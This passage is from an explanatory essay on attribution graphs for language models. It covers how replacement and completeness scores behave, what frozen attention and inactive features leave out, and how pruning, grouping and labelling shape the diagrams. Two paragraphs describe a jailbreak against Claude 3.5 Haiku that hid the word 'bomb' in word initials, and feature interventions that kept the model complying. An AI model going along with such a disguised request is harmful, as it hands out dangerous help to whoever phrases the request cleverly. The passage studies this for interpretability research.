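So the same graph scores about 0.50 on one measure and 0.75 on the other. To see why, imagine tracing backwards from the output at random, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. Every trace ends at the token or at an error. The replacement score is the chance that it ends at the token. The completeness score is the proportion of all the steps, over many traces, that don't land on an error. A trace can land on an error only once, at its very last step, but it may take several good steps before that. If $n$ is the average number of steps, then

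$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{n}.$$

In the example $n$ is 2.05, the sum of the weights, and $1 - 0.505/2.05$ is again 0.75.

Completeness can therefore stay high while the replacement score falls sharply. In a simple chain of features where each node gets 20% of its input from an error, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so it falls to 0.51 after three steps, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. Ameisen and colleagues say that completeness gives more "partial credit".

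### Cross-layer and per-layer scores on one prompt

The prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" comes from a list that Ameisen and colleagues used while developing the method. 18L completes it with "telephone". The graph for this prompt has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with their CLT, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with PLTs that have the same total number of features.

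These four numbers come from one prompt and may not be typical of the two methods. When Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores over their 260 evaluation prompts, switching from PLTs to a CLT gave the largest improvement, and adding features gave large but diminishing gains.

On this prompt the two methods differ by 0.24 in replacement but only 0.02 in completeness, and the formula above suggests why. Assuming the published scores follow the definitions given here, solving it for $n$ gives about 2 steps for the CLT ($0.39/0.20$) and about 2.9 for the PLTs ($0.63/0.22$). Each step back is about as likely to hit an error with either method, but a trace through the PLT graph takes nearly one step more. Most of the CLT's advantage on this prompt thus seems to come from taking fewer steps, and much less from a lower chance of error at each step. Having fewer steps is a real advantage only if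 the original model's computation doesn't include the extra ones.

### What absolute values hide

The influence matrix uses the absolute value of each edge so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Suppose a feature contributes +10 to a target and an error contributes −9, so the total is 1. Dividing each by the total would give "shares" of 10 and −9, and multiplying such numbers along a path would soon give meaningless values. With absolute values, the shares are 10/19 and 9/19, and products of such shares stay between 0 and 1.

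Suppose a transcoder predicts that a feature contributes 10 to a target when the true contribution is 1. The error node then contributes −9 to correct the mistake. Measured by absolute value, the feature counts as explaining 53% of the target, but removing the error would multiply the target's value by ten.

The next table repeats this calculation for other predictions, always with a true contribution of 1. The last column shows the result when negative weights are set to zero instead.

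| Transcoder predicts | Error | Share explained, absolute values | Share explained, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −9 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| −9 | 10 | 0.47 | 0 |

If the right answer is 1, a transcoder that predicts 10 scores slightly better than one that predicts 0.5, and one that predicts −9 scores nearly 0.5 despite having the wrong sign. As the overshoot grows without limit, the score approaches 0.5. Setting negative values to zero penalizes predictions with the wrong sign, but it gives the prediction of 10 a perfect score.

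The share can also understate a feature's contribution. If a feature contributes +2 and two errors at different positions contribute +10 and −10, the feature's share is 2/22, or 9%, even though removing both errors would leave the target unchanged.

Overshoots this large are unlikely for an MLP's output as a whole, but they can happen in the single direction that a target feature reads if the MLP wrote almost nothing there. The graph's edges keep their signs, so anyone whose conclusion depends on a particular node can check its largest inputs for a feature and an error that cancel each other out.

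### Comparing scores across kinds of model

Researchers have begun to build graphs for long conversations and for models that generate images, but the resulting scores are best compared within one study. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* tested three sparse dictionaries on unpruned graphs from 300 held-out conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. The "nested" dictionary had the highest replacement and completeness scores at every conversation length, and the turn-averaged dictionary had the lowest. The nested dictionary also had a slightly worse reconstruction error than the purely token-by-token one (0.167 against 0.162), so the best dictionary on one measure need not be the best on another.

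The first obstacle to comparing results across studies is that models produce different kinds of output. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a replacement model would almost never agree with it by luck. A random guesser would agree with a ten-label image classifier 10% of the time. A diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, doesn't choose a token, so top-1 agreement doesn't apply. *DifFRACT* (2026), which brings circuit tracing to diffusion models, scores nodes by their influence on a chosen target feature.

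Reasoning models write a long chain of text before they answer, but a graph covers only one token of the output. A graph for the final answer may have an excellent score simply because the model is copying a number it wrote a few lines earlier. The model computed that number at earlier tokens, each of which would need its own graph.

Studies also differ in what they count as error. The graphs in *DifFRACT* are so large that running a backward pass for every feature is infeasible. Its program expands only the features that seem most likely to influence the target and moves the contributions of the rest into "truncation-error" nodes to preserve the totals. The error share therefore combines what the dictionary failed to learn with what the program did not trace, and more computation would reduce it without any improvement in the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues similarly count unexplored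 nodes as errors for long prompts. Among the open tools, the *circuit-tracer* fork also limits graphs to 7,500 feature nodes by default, according to its PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

The names of the scores don't have a fixed meaning. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's completeness and replacement scores for a subgraph count only the features that someone has placed in a group. Leaving out a feature would therefore lower the scores even if the transcoder captured it perfectly. Pruning a graph also lowers its scores, because Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors.

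Researchers can't tell which model they understand better by comparing a replacement score of 0.6 for a chat model with one of 0.8 for an image model. A fair comparison would at least require both graphs to have the same kind of target and the same rule for errors. Even then, the prompts for one model might be easier.

### How many prompts the graphs illuminate

None of the four measures gives the share of prompts on which readers learn something from a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method on prompts they had chosen, so the share for arbitrary text could be quite different. The published case studies come from the prompts where the graphs did give insight.

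A graph's two scores don't settle whether it is useful. Ameisen and colleagues say they found interesting mechanisms in their examples despite the error nodes, so a graph with a mediocre score can be useful. A graph with a high score can also be useless, because neither score measures what the method leaves out by design, such as why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in their dictionaries and to flag prompts the method handles badly, but they say they don't treat the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise.

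### What a score of 0.8 does not mean

A graph can have a replacement score of 0.8 even if its features alone would give a different answer from the original model. Suppose the features raise the logit of one candidate token by 8 and the errors raise it by 2, while for a second token the figures are 8.5 and 1. The original model ranks the first token higher, by 10 to 9.5. If the features trace back to the prompt without further error, the graph for the first token has a replacement score of exactly 0.8. Without the errors, the second token would rank higher, by 8.5 to 8.

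Both scores only separate error nodes from everything else, so a feature that nobody can interpret counts as much as a clear one, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that anyone understands 80% of the computation. A graph that used the original model's neurons in place of features would get a perfect score, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, but it would consist of thousands of polysemantic neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues compare their dictionaries with neurons, they set weakly active neurons to zero, because the more active ones are easier to interpret, and the neurons then have errors too. They also point out that their descriptions of features are usually much too coarse to match when the features are active, and neither score includes this source of error.

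The completeness score is a weighted average over all the nodes, so a graph can score well without explaining the node that matters most to the reader. If a feature for harmful requests carries 5% of the total weight and gets all of its input from error nodes, the score is only 0.05 lower than it would be if the feature had no error input. The graph could still score 0.8 without showing a safety researcher what in the prompt had triggered the feature.

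## What is left out without appearing as error

Error nodes represent what the transcoders failed to predict, but they don't show why attention heads attended where they did or anything about features that stayed off. Either can determine a model's answer, so a graph can score well on coverage and still omit what determined it.

### Frozen attention patterns

An attention head works out how much to draw on each earlier position by giving that position a score. Write $x_q$ for the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query side) and $x_k$ for the stream at a position that might supply it (the key side). Leaving aside a scaling constant, the score is

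$$s(q,k) = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix the head has learned. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1. The local replacement model takes these weights as given, so its edges include what each head copied but give no credit to the features behind the scores. And because the recorded weights are exact, there is no discrepancy for an error node to carry.

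Suppose a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob and ends with the word "Aunt", and the model is a single attention head that copies whichever name has the matching title. "Sally" gets an attention score of 3 and "Bob" gets 0, so their attention weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. If copying a name at full weight adds 10 to its logit, "Sally" gets 9.5 and "Bob" gets 0.5. The graph for "Sally" has one edge, from the earlier "Sally" token, with no error and perfect coverage scores. It has no edge from the final "Aunt", even though that word determined which name the head copied. If the last word is changed to "Uncle", the original model switches to "Bob", but the local replacement model keeps its frozen attention weights and still ranks "Sally" first.

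Ameisen and colleagues found the same failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token to "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit. A reader learns only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word had occurred before. The graph leaves out why that matters here: "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time, and the current word is "Aunt" again. Researchers call this pattern completion *induction* and had already explained it in tiny attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is in a sense a step backward.

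The missing step is easy to guess for induction but much harder for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, offering (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the token "B" itself, but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. By inspecting activations, they found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but they could only conjecture how the features affected attention. They say they focused their case studies on prompts where attention was not central, and that on many others, leaving out how attention is computed made the graphs "essentially useless".

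Freezing attention patterns can also change the result of an experiment. The companion study of Haiku includes a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals) that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words. Haiku began to comply, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a sentence contribute to "However". When the researchers set those features to zero and kept the attention patterns frozen, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let the patterns change in response, Haiku went on complying.

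### Tracing a score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that the stream at any position is a sum of active features, a constant $b$ and a reconstruction error $e$:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

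$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j + (\text{terms involving } b \text{ or } e),$$

where $i$ runs over the features on the query side and $j$ over those on the key side. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and Kamath and colleagues call the list a *QK attribution*. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so a researcher sorts them and reads the largest.

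Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can run through a chain of heads in successive layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. If each layer has 12 heads, an edge that crosses five layers can go through any one of them or bypass attention at each layer, which gives $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes, ignoring the choice of positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by building the graph from the autoencoders' features and connecting only adjacent layers. Each attention-mediated step then goes through one head at a time, so they can compute each head's share of the edge.

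On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. In an earlier step, which the method also traces, other heads copy "Aunt" to the "Sally" token through an interaction between "first name" features and features for titles that precede names. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the 3–10% of heads that contributed most and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from their key-side input. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They probably had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

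On the World War II question, the heads favour tokens with "correct answer" features, and favour them more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they report that the experiments support the mechanism. They then asked why the "correct answer" features were active on 1945. The graph traces them to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. The method therefore recovered how Haiku picked the option but only part of how it recognised the right date, and the error nodes mark where the rest is missing.

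It also revealed a mechanism that would not be visible in a graph with all the heads added together. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to fairly similar features on the word "banana", which don't explain the difference. The two answers depend on different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

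Without transcoders, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so edges through them may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. The attention scores also contain the autoencoders' errors. An attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 against a single rival that scores 0, 0.5 against one that scores 3, and 0.05 against one that scores 6. Explaining the score of 3 may therefore explain very little about the weight. Kamath and colleagues can compute the rivals' scores too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter. They describe their case studies as first attempts, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed on unselected prompts.

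It would be useful to also measure how much of each attention score remains unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does a version of this. It splits the space a head uses for matching into interpretable parts, then calculates how much each part contributes to the score and how much is left over. Its two worked cases are heads that select items of a given category and heads that track which items belong together.

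### Replacing the attention layers

A more ambitious fix is to train a sparse replacement for attention, as transcoders are for MLPs. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's team tried this with a layer of many simple heads. They found some interpretable heads but ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

They had more success with *multi-token transcoders*, whose features move between positions using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads, so reading heads individually can mislead. But multi-token transcoders can't explain the attention patterns, because they inherit them from the original model.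 In a separate experiment, the team tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but the simplest pairs didn't reproduce them accurately with a reasonably small number of active features.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a working full replacement layer for attention, called Lorsa. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads of each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at any token. Each new head writes in only one direction, and groups of heads share the weights that compute attention scores. Lorsa's heads include several known types, such as induction heads, and about a quarter correspond to behaviour that the original model spreads over multiple heads. In automated tests on the small model Pythia-160M, Lorsa's heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder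 features (better in six comparisons, worse in three and tied in 15).

Unlike a multi-token transcoder, a Lorsa head computes its own attention pattern, so researchers can ask which features produced it. But Lorsa is trained only to match the attention layer's output, which it could do while attending to different positions. He and colleagues note that Lorsa's score computations don't simply copy the original's. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attends somewhere is therefore a hypothesis about the original heads. Lorsa's output also has reconstruction error, which a graph must include as additional error nodes. Kamath and colleagues had set aside multi-token transcoders and autoencoders on attention outputs because errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

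Some of Lorsa's error may be avoidable. A substantial fraction of its parameters are "dead", meaning they never contribute. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that starting the new heads in the directions the original heads use leaves far fewer of them dead and improves reconstruction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder and Lorsa nodes, and lists the feature pairs that contribute to each Lorsa head's attention, but it gives no coverage scores for the graphs.

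The alternative is to change the model, as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens, until only 0.22% remained in use. Its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. They then trained CLTs for both versions and traced the heads behind the edges of ten graphs. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2.

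The CLTs for both versions had replacement scores above 80%, so the score didn't reflect how tangled the attention behind the ordinary model's edges was. The simpler graphs explain the retrained model, though, and nearly equal loss doesn't imply that the two models work alike. In Draye and colleagues' toy experiment, two small transformers learned to add two-digit numbers with very different attention patterns.

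### Features that were switched off

The graph leaves out any feature whose activation is zero, because its outgoing edges are also zero. This is usually sensible, since nearly all features are off at any given token. But a feature can be off because other features pushed it below its threshold, and the model's answer may depend on that. If the transcoder correctly predicts that the feature is off, the omission creates no error.

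Hallucination is the clearest example. Haiku doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Haiku declines by default because these features receive input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt. Features for unfamiliar names add to that input. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are then weak or off.

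An ordinary attribution graph leaves out inactive features and their inputs. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 4 and gets +6 from the chat format. For Batkin, the unfamiliar name adds 2, so the feature is active at 8. For Jordan, the known-entity features contribute −5, so the total is 1 and the feature is off. The graph for "Basketball" then has no node for this feature and doesn't show the +6 or the −5. It could trace "Basketball" back to Jordan without showing why Haiku answered instead of declining.

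Anthropic's researchers found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and looking for features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This reduces tens of millions of candidates to a short list. A researcher can then add a listed feature to the graph for the prompt where it is inactive and compute its incoming edges.

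Interventions mostly supported the proposed circuit. Strengthening the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, and weakening the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably incomplete. The circuit may still explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led Haiku to decline.

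Comparing prompts only finds features that are active in at least one of the prompts chosen. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that adding suspected features by hand gives up some of the method's main benefit, which is that researchers can explore a graph without a hypothesis. One of their ideas is to remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on. That would miss any feature that stays off when only one of its inhibitors is removed. If a second feature also contributed −5 in the example above, removing either one would leave the total at 1, still below the threshold.

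Looking at the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because many of those weights are meaningless interference. Filtering out the interference by keeping only connections between features that are active together would also discard the connections that matter here, since a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it.

Both omissions affected the jailbreak. Haiku didn't refuse immediately after spelling out "BOMB", and the graphs for the next few words contained mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. When the researchers compared them with a direct request that Haiku refused, they found two plausible harm-related features that were only weakly active on "BOMB". They suspected that Haiku had not yet combined the word with the instruction to make a bomb. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at ten times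 its later strength produced an immediate refusal, but only when they left the attention patterns free to change.

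## Pruning, grouping and labelling as acts of interpretation

A raw attribution graph is far too large to read, so researchers delete most of it, merge what remains into groups, name the groups and choose which ones to draw. The resulting diagrams in published papers have perhaps a dozen boxes. Researchers make choices at every step, and the error nodes do not show whether those choices were good.

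### Pruning

The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues removes nodes first and then edges. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output (the $q$ of the influence matrix) and keeps them from the top down until they account for about 80% of the total. It then recalculates the shares and influence scores within the smaller graph and gives each remaining edge the score

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{t,s}\, q_t,$$

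which is the share of the target's input that the edge supplies, multiplied by the target's influence. (For an output node, $q_t$ is the token's probability.) The highest-scoring edges stay until they account for about 98% of the total. Because of the recalculation, this is 98% of what the node pruning left, and the original graph no longer enters into it.

With these defaults the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand, to preserve the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they published the graph at four settings of the node threshold:

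| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. No row in the table is obviously the right place to stop, and a reader who sees only the 27-node graph can't tell which of the other 209 nodes would have changed the interpretation.

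The same threshold can also give graphs of very different sizes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) worked with graphs of Gemma-2-2B made from per-layer transcoders. On their denser examples, a threshold of 0.7 left around 585 features per graph, and they needed to lower it to 0.4 to get 40 to 80. Users of the *circuit-tracer* library choose the node and edge thresholds, which Hanna and colleagues' sample code sets at 0.8 and 0.95.

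The pruning algorithm evaluates nodes individually, before anyone has grouped them. Suppose a graph has 16 features for one concept, each with an influence score of 0.1, and 80 features for another concept, each with a score of 0.005. The 16 strong features add up to 1.6, which is 80% of the total score of 2, so an algorithm with an 80% threshold keeps them and deletes all 80 weak ones. Yet the weak features have a combined score of 0.4, four times that of any feature that was kept. Pruning can therefore remove a concept that the transcoder has spread over many features before a researcher can notice that those features belong together.

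### Why removed nodes count as error

Suppose a feature gets 60% of its input from features that survive pruning, 30% from features that don't, and 10% from an error node. Before pruning, 90% of its input comes from non-error nodes. If we ignored the deleted features when recalculating this share, it would be 60 out of 70, or 86%. If pruning had removed the error node too, it would be 100%. With this method, someone could get a score of 100% by deleting everything except a single chain of features.

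This is why Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as errors, which gives 60% here. Pruning can't improve a score under this rule, because any of the random traces described earlier that used to pass through a deleted node now stops there and counts as ending in an error. More traces therefore end in errors, and none gets longer.

The rule also makes sense from the reader's position, because the graph doesn't explain a contribution whether the transcoder failed to predict it or someone deleted the feature that made it. However, a researcher can bring back a deleted node by raising the threshold.

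### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many of the nodes seem to have the same role, like the three features for the word "Digital" in the first acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features into *supernodes*, shown as boxes in their diagrams.

One reason so many features look alike is *feature splitting*, in which a large dictionary has many narrow features where a person would want one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Individual features were active on only some of the prompts, and they seemed to get narrower as the dictionary grew. So a box labelled "say 'during'" would contain different features on different prompts, and the analyst decides that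 they are the same thing.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar edges. They choose whichever grounds suit the point they want to make about the mechanism, so the groups depend partly on the claim the diagram is meant to illustrate. In their graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for other celebrities, and for Jordan along with unrelated concepts. One member responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including it is defensible, since only its response to Jordan matters on this prompt, but readers can't learn any of this from the supernode's label.

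To draw an arrow from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$, they calculate

$$E_{S \to T} = \sum_{j \in T} w_j \sum_{i \in S} A'_{j,i}, \qquad w_j = \frac{f_j}{\sum_{k \in T} f_k}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the nodes in the source group and $j$ over those in the target group, $A'$ contains the normalized edge weights, and $f_j$ is the fraction of node $j$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The result is a weighted average over the target group, with little weight on nodes that get most of their input from within the group.

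For example, let the target group have two features. T1 gets 60% of its input from the source group and the rest from elsewhere outside its own group, so $f = 1$. T2 gets 80% of its input from T1 and 20% from the source group, so $f = 0.2$. The arrow's weight is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.53,$$

while a plain average would give 0.4. The formula treats T1 as the place where information enters the group. It also hides the step from T1 to T2, because a single box has no room for it. Whatever computation happens between members of a group disappears from the diagram.

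Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. A single arrow couldn't represent a group that mixed features that raise a target with features that lower it. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their decoder vectors or on the graph's edges, but no method could produce the range of groups they needed for their claims. They therefore grouped features by hand, a process they call "inherently somewhat subjective". They didn't measure how coherent the groups were, so readers have to judge that from the interactive graphs.

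### Labels and the sum 36 + 59

A researcher labelling a feature can look at the passages on which it is most active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. Early-layer features tend to respond to particular words and late-layer features tend to promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Middle-layer features are more abstract and take more work.

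Researchers can check the labels of arithmetic features because they can list all the inputs. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the supernode graph of Haiku has several parallel paths. One deals with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which feeds features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer with varying precision. In one, features for "about 30" and "about 59" feed a feature for a sum of about 92. The paths meet in features for a sum ending in 95, and Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues largely confirmed this structure by changing feature values inside Haiku.

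These labels come from a grid for each feature. Each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign for one pair of numbers from 0 to 99, so the grid covers every prompt of this kind. A feature that tracks the sum makes diagonal stripes, and one that tracks the last digits of the two inputs makes a lattice of dots.

When Ameisen and colleagues had only text examples to go on, they made many mistakes. They labelled a "_6 + _9" feature "sum ends in 5", because in the passages where it was active, the number that followed ended in 5. Of the 10,000 sums on the grid, 1,000 have an answer ending in 5, but only 100 add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 (or 200 if the order doesn't matter). A reader relying on the wrong label would expect the feature to be active on at least five times as many sums as it is. The researchers also struggled to tell apart features with different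 degrees of precision, and to tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or whether those inputs were just common in their text.

The wrong label would have spoiled the explanation too, because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't detect their sum in general. Each number makes a separate contribution to the pre-activation $h$, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

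If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it as well. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which sums to 5. An intermediate step is therefore needed, and the "_6 + _9" features provide it. Labelling one of them "sum ends in 5" would remove this step from the diagram and leave an arrow from the digits to the sum that no single feature of this kind could implement.

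Most behaviour has no equivalent of the arithmetic grid. Nobody can list every harmful request, so a label such as "harmful request" rests on examples alone. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their broad labels outside arithmetic group together features that have distinct roles at different depths of the network.

### What the diagram leaves undrawn

After labelling the groups, researchers still have to decide which to draw. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem" features in the addition graphs, so they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams alone would account for.

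The scores in their evaluations, including those in the pruning table above, therefore apply to the graphs and not to the diagrams. If a method's pruned graphs average 0.7 on completeness, a reader still can't tell how complete an eight-box diagram made from one of them is. The choice is reasonable if a diagram only has to point out an interesting mechanism, but it means a diagram can't support a claim that its boxes are *all* that matters, even on the one prompt.

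Birardi and Paulo (2026) report scores for a hand-made diagram of this kind on Neuronpedia in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revised version of the probe-prompting paper cited earlier for its glossary. The diagram's prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". It has 21 features in five groups, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, counting only the grouped features. So less than a third of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through the groups without interruption. Their own graph of the prompt, built with Gemma's cross-layer transcoder, has 1,182 features after initial pruning by influence.

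### Automating the annotation

Annotating one graph by hand takes an estimated one to two hours. Several groups have tried to automate the work, partly to save time and partly to make the decisions explicit.

The simplest approach is to have a language model do the labelling and grouping. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes. The same model then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the remaining features in batches, and made a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, depending on the graph's size.

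They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for the pipeline's groups when the pipeline handled 50 features, which gives groups of similar size. In the other test, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate some feature in the group, and it scored 81.8% for human groups and 81.7% for the pipeline's. Random groups scored 22.1% and 54.7% on the two tests. The second test is fairer, because in the first a language model judges groups by the same kind of written descriptions that a language model used to form them, which should favour the pipeline.

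The instructions also tell GPT-5 mini to produce a "cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt" and to discard features that aren't meaningfully connected to the prompt and its output. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the three most probable answers while it works. If the original network had reached its answer through an irrelevant cue, the features for that cue are the ones GPT-5 mini would be most likely to discard. The pipeline does keep some surprising features, though. For "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma completes with "Fork", it kept groups about rivers even though the prompt never mentions rivers, and Gemma's longer continuations did name a river. Patel and colleagues found this example by generating 1,000 graphs, having another model rate how interesting they were, and reading the top ten,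 two of which seemed worth presenting.

The pipeline ignores a feature's layer, position and edges. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure. The "_6 + _9" mistake would lead us to expect this from a method that relies on text examples.

*Probe prompting* avoids this reliance by testing features on new prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five short variations, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo's program records where each feature peaks on each variation, then labels the feature by fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the variations is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words ("is", "the") is a "say X" feature, named after the content word nearby. One feature in layer 20 looks like a detector for "is" on the original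 prompt. On the variations it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the program calls it "Say (capital)".

A critic can trace each assignment to a rule and change that rule. But Birardi and Paulo set the cut-offs by refining them on pilot graphs, and they haven't measured how the groups would change if the cut-offs moved by 10 or 20%.

To check the groups, they tried to swap one fact for another, for example by suppressing the features for Indiana and amplifying those for Minnesota. A swap succeeded if Gemma's answer changed to the new capital. Because damaging a model is easy, they also ran a control using random features from outside the groups, matched for number and layer. In three of the four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely led to the intended new answer.

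| Subject | Pairs tested | Success, labelled groups | Success, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A further control, which used the most influential features regardless of label, had a success rate below 8% in every subject. For each pair, the success rate counts the best result over several combinations of groups and a search over steering strengths. The random features had a similar search, so the search doesn't explain the gap. The labels clearly carry information about what the features do, at least for questions with two factual steps in one small model. The low figure for paintings could come from the groups, the graphs or the transcoder,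 and Birardi and Paulo can't tell which.

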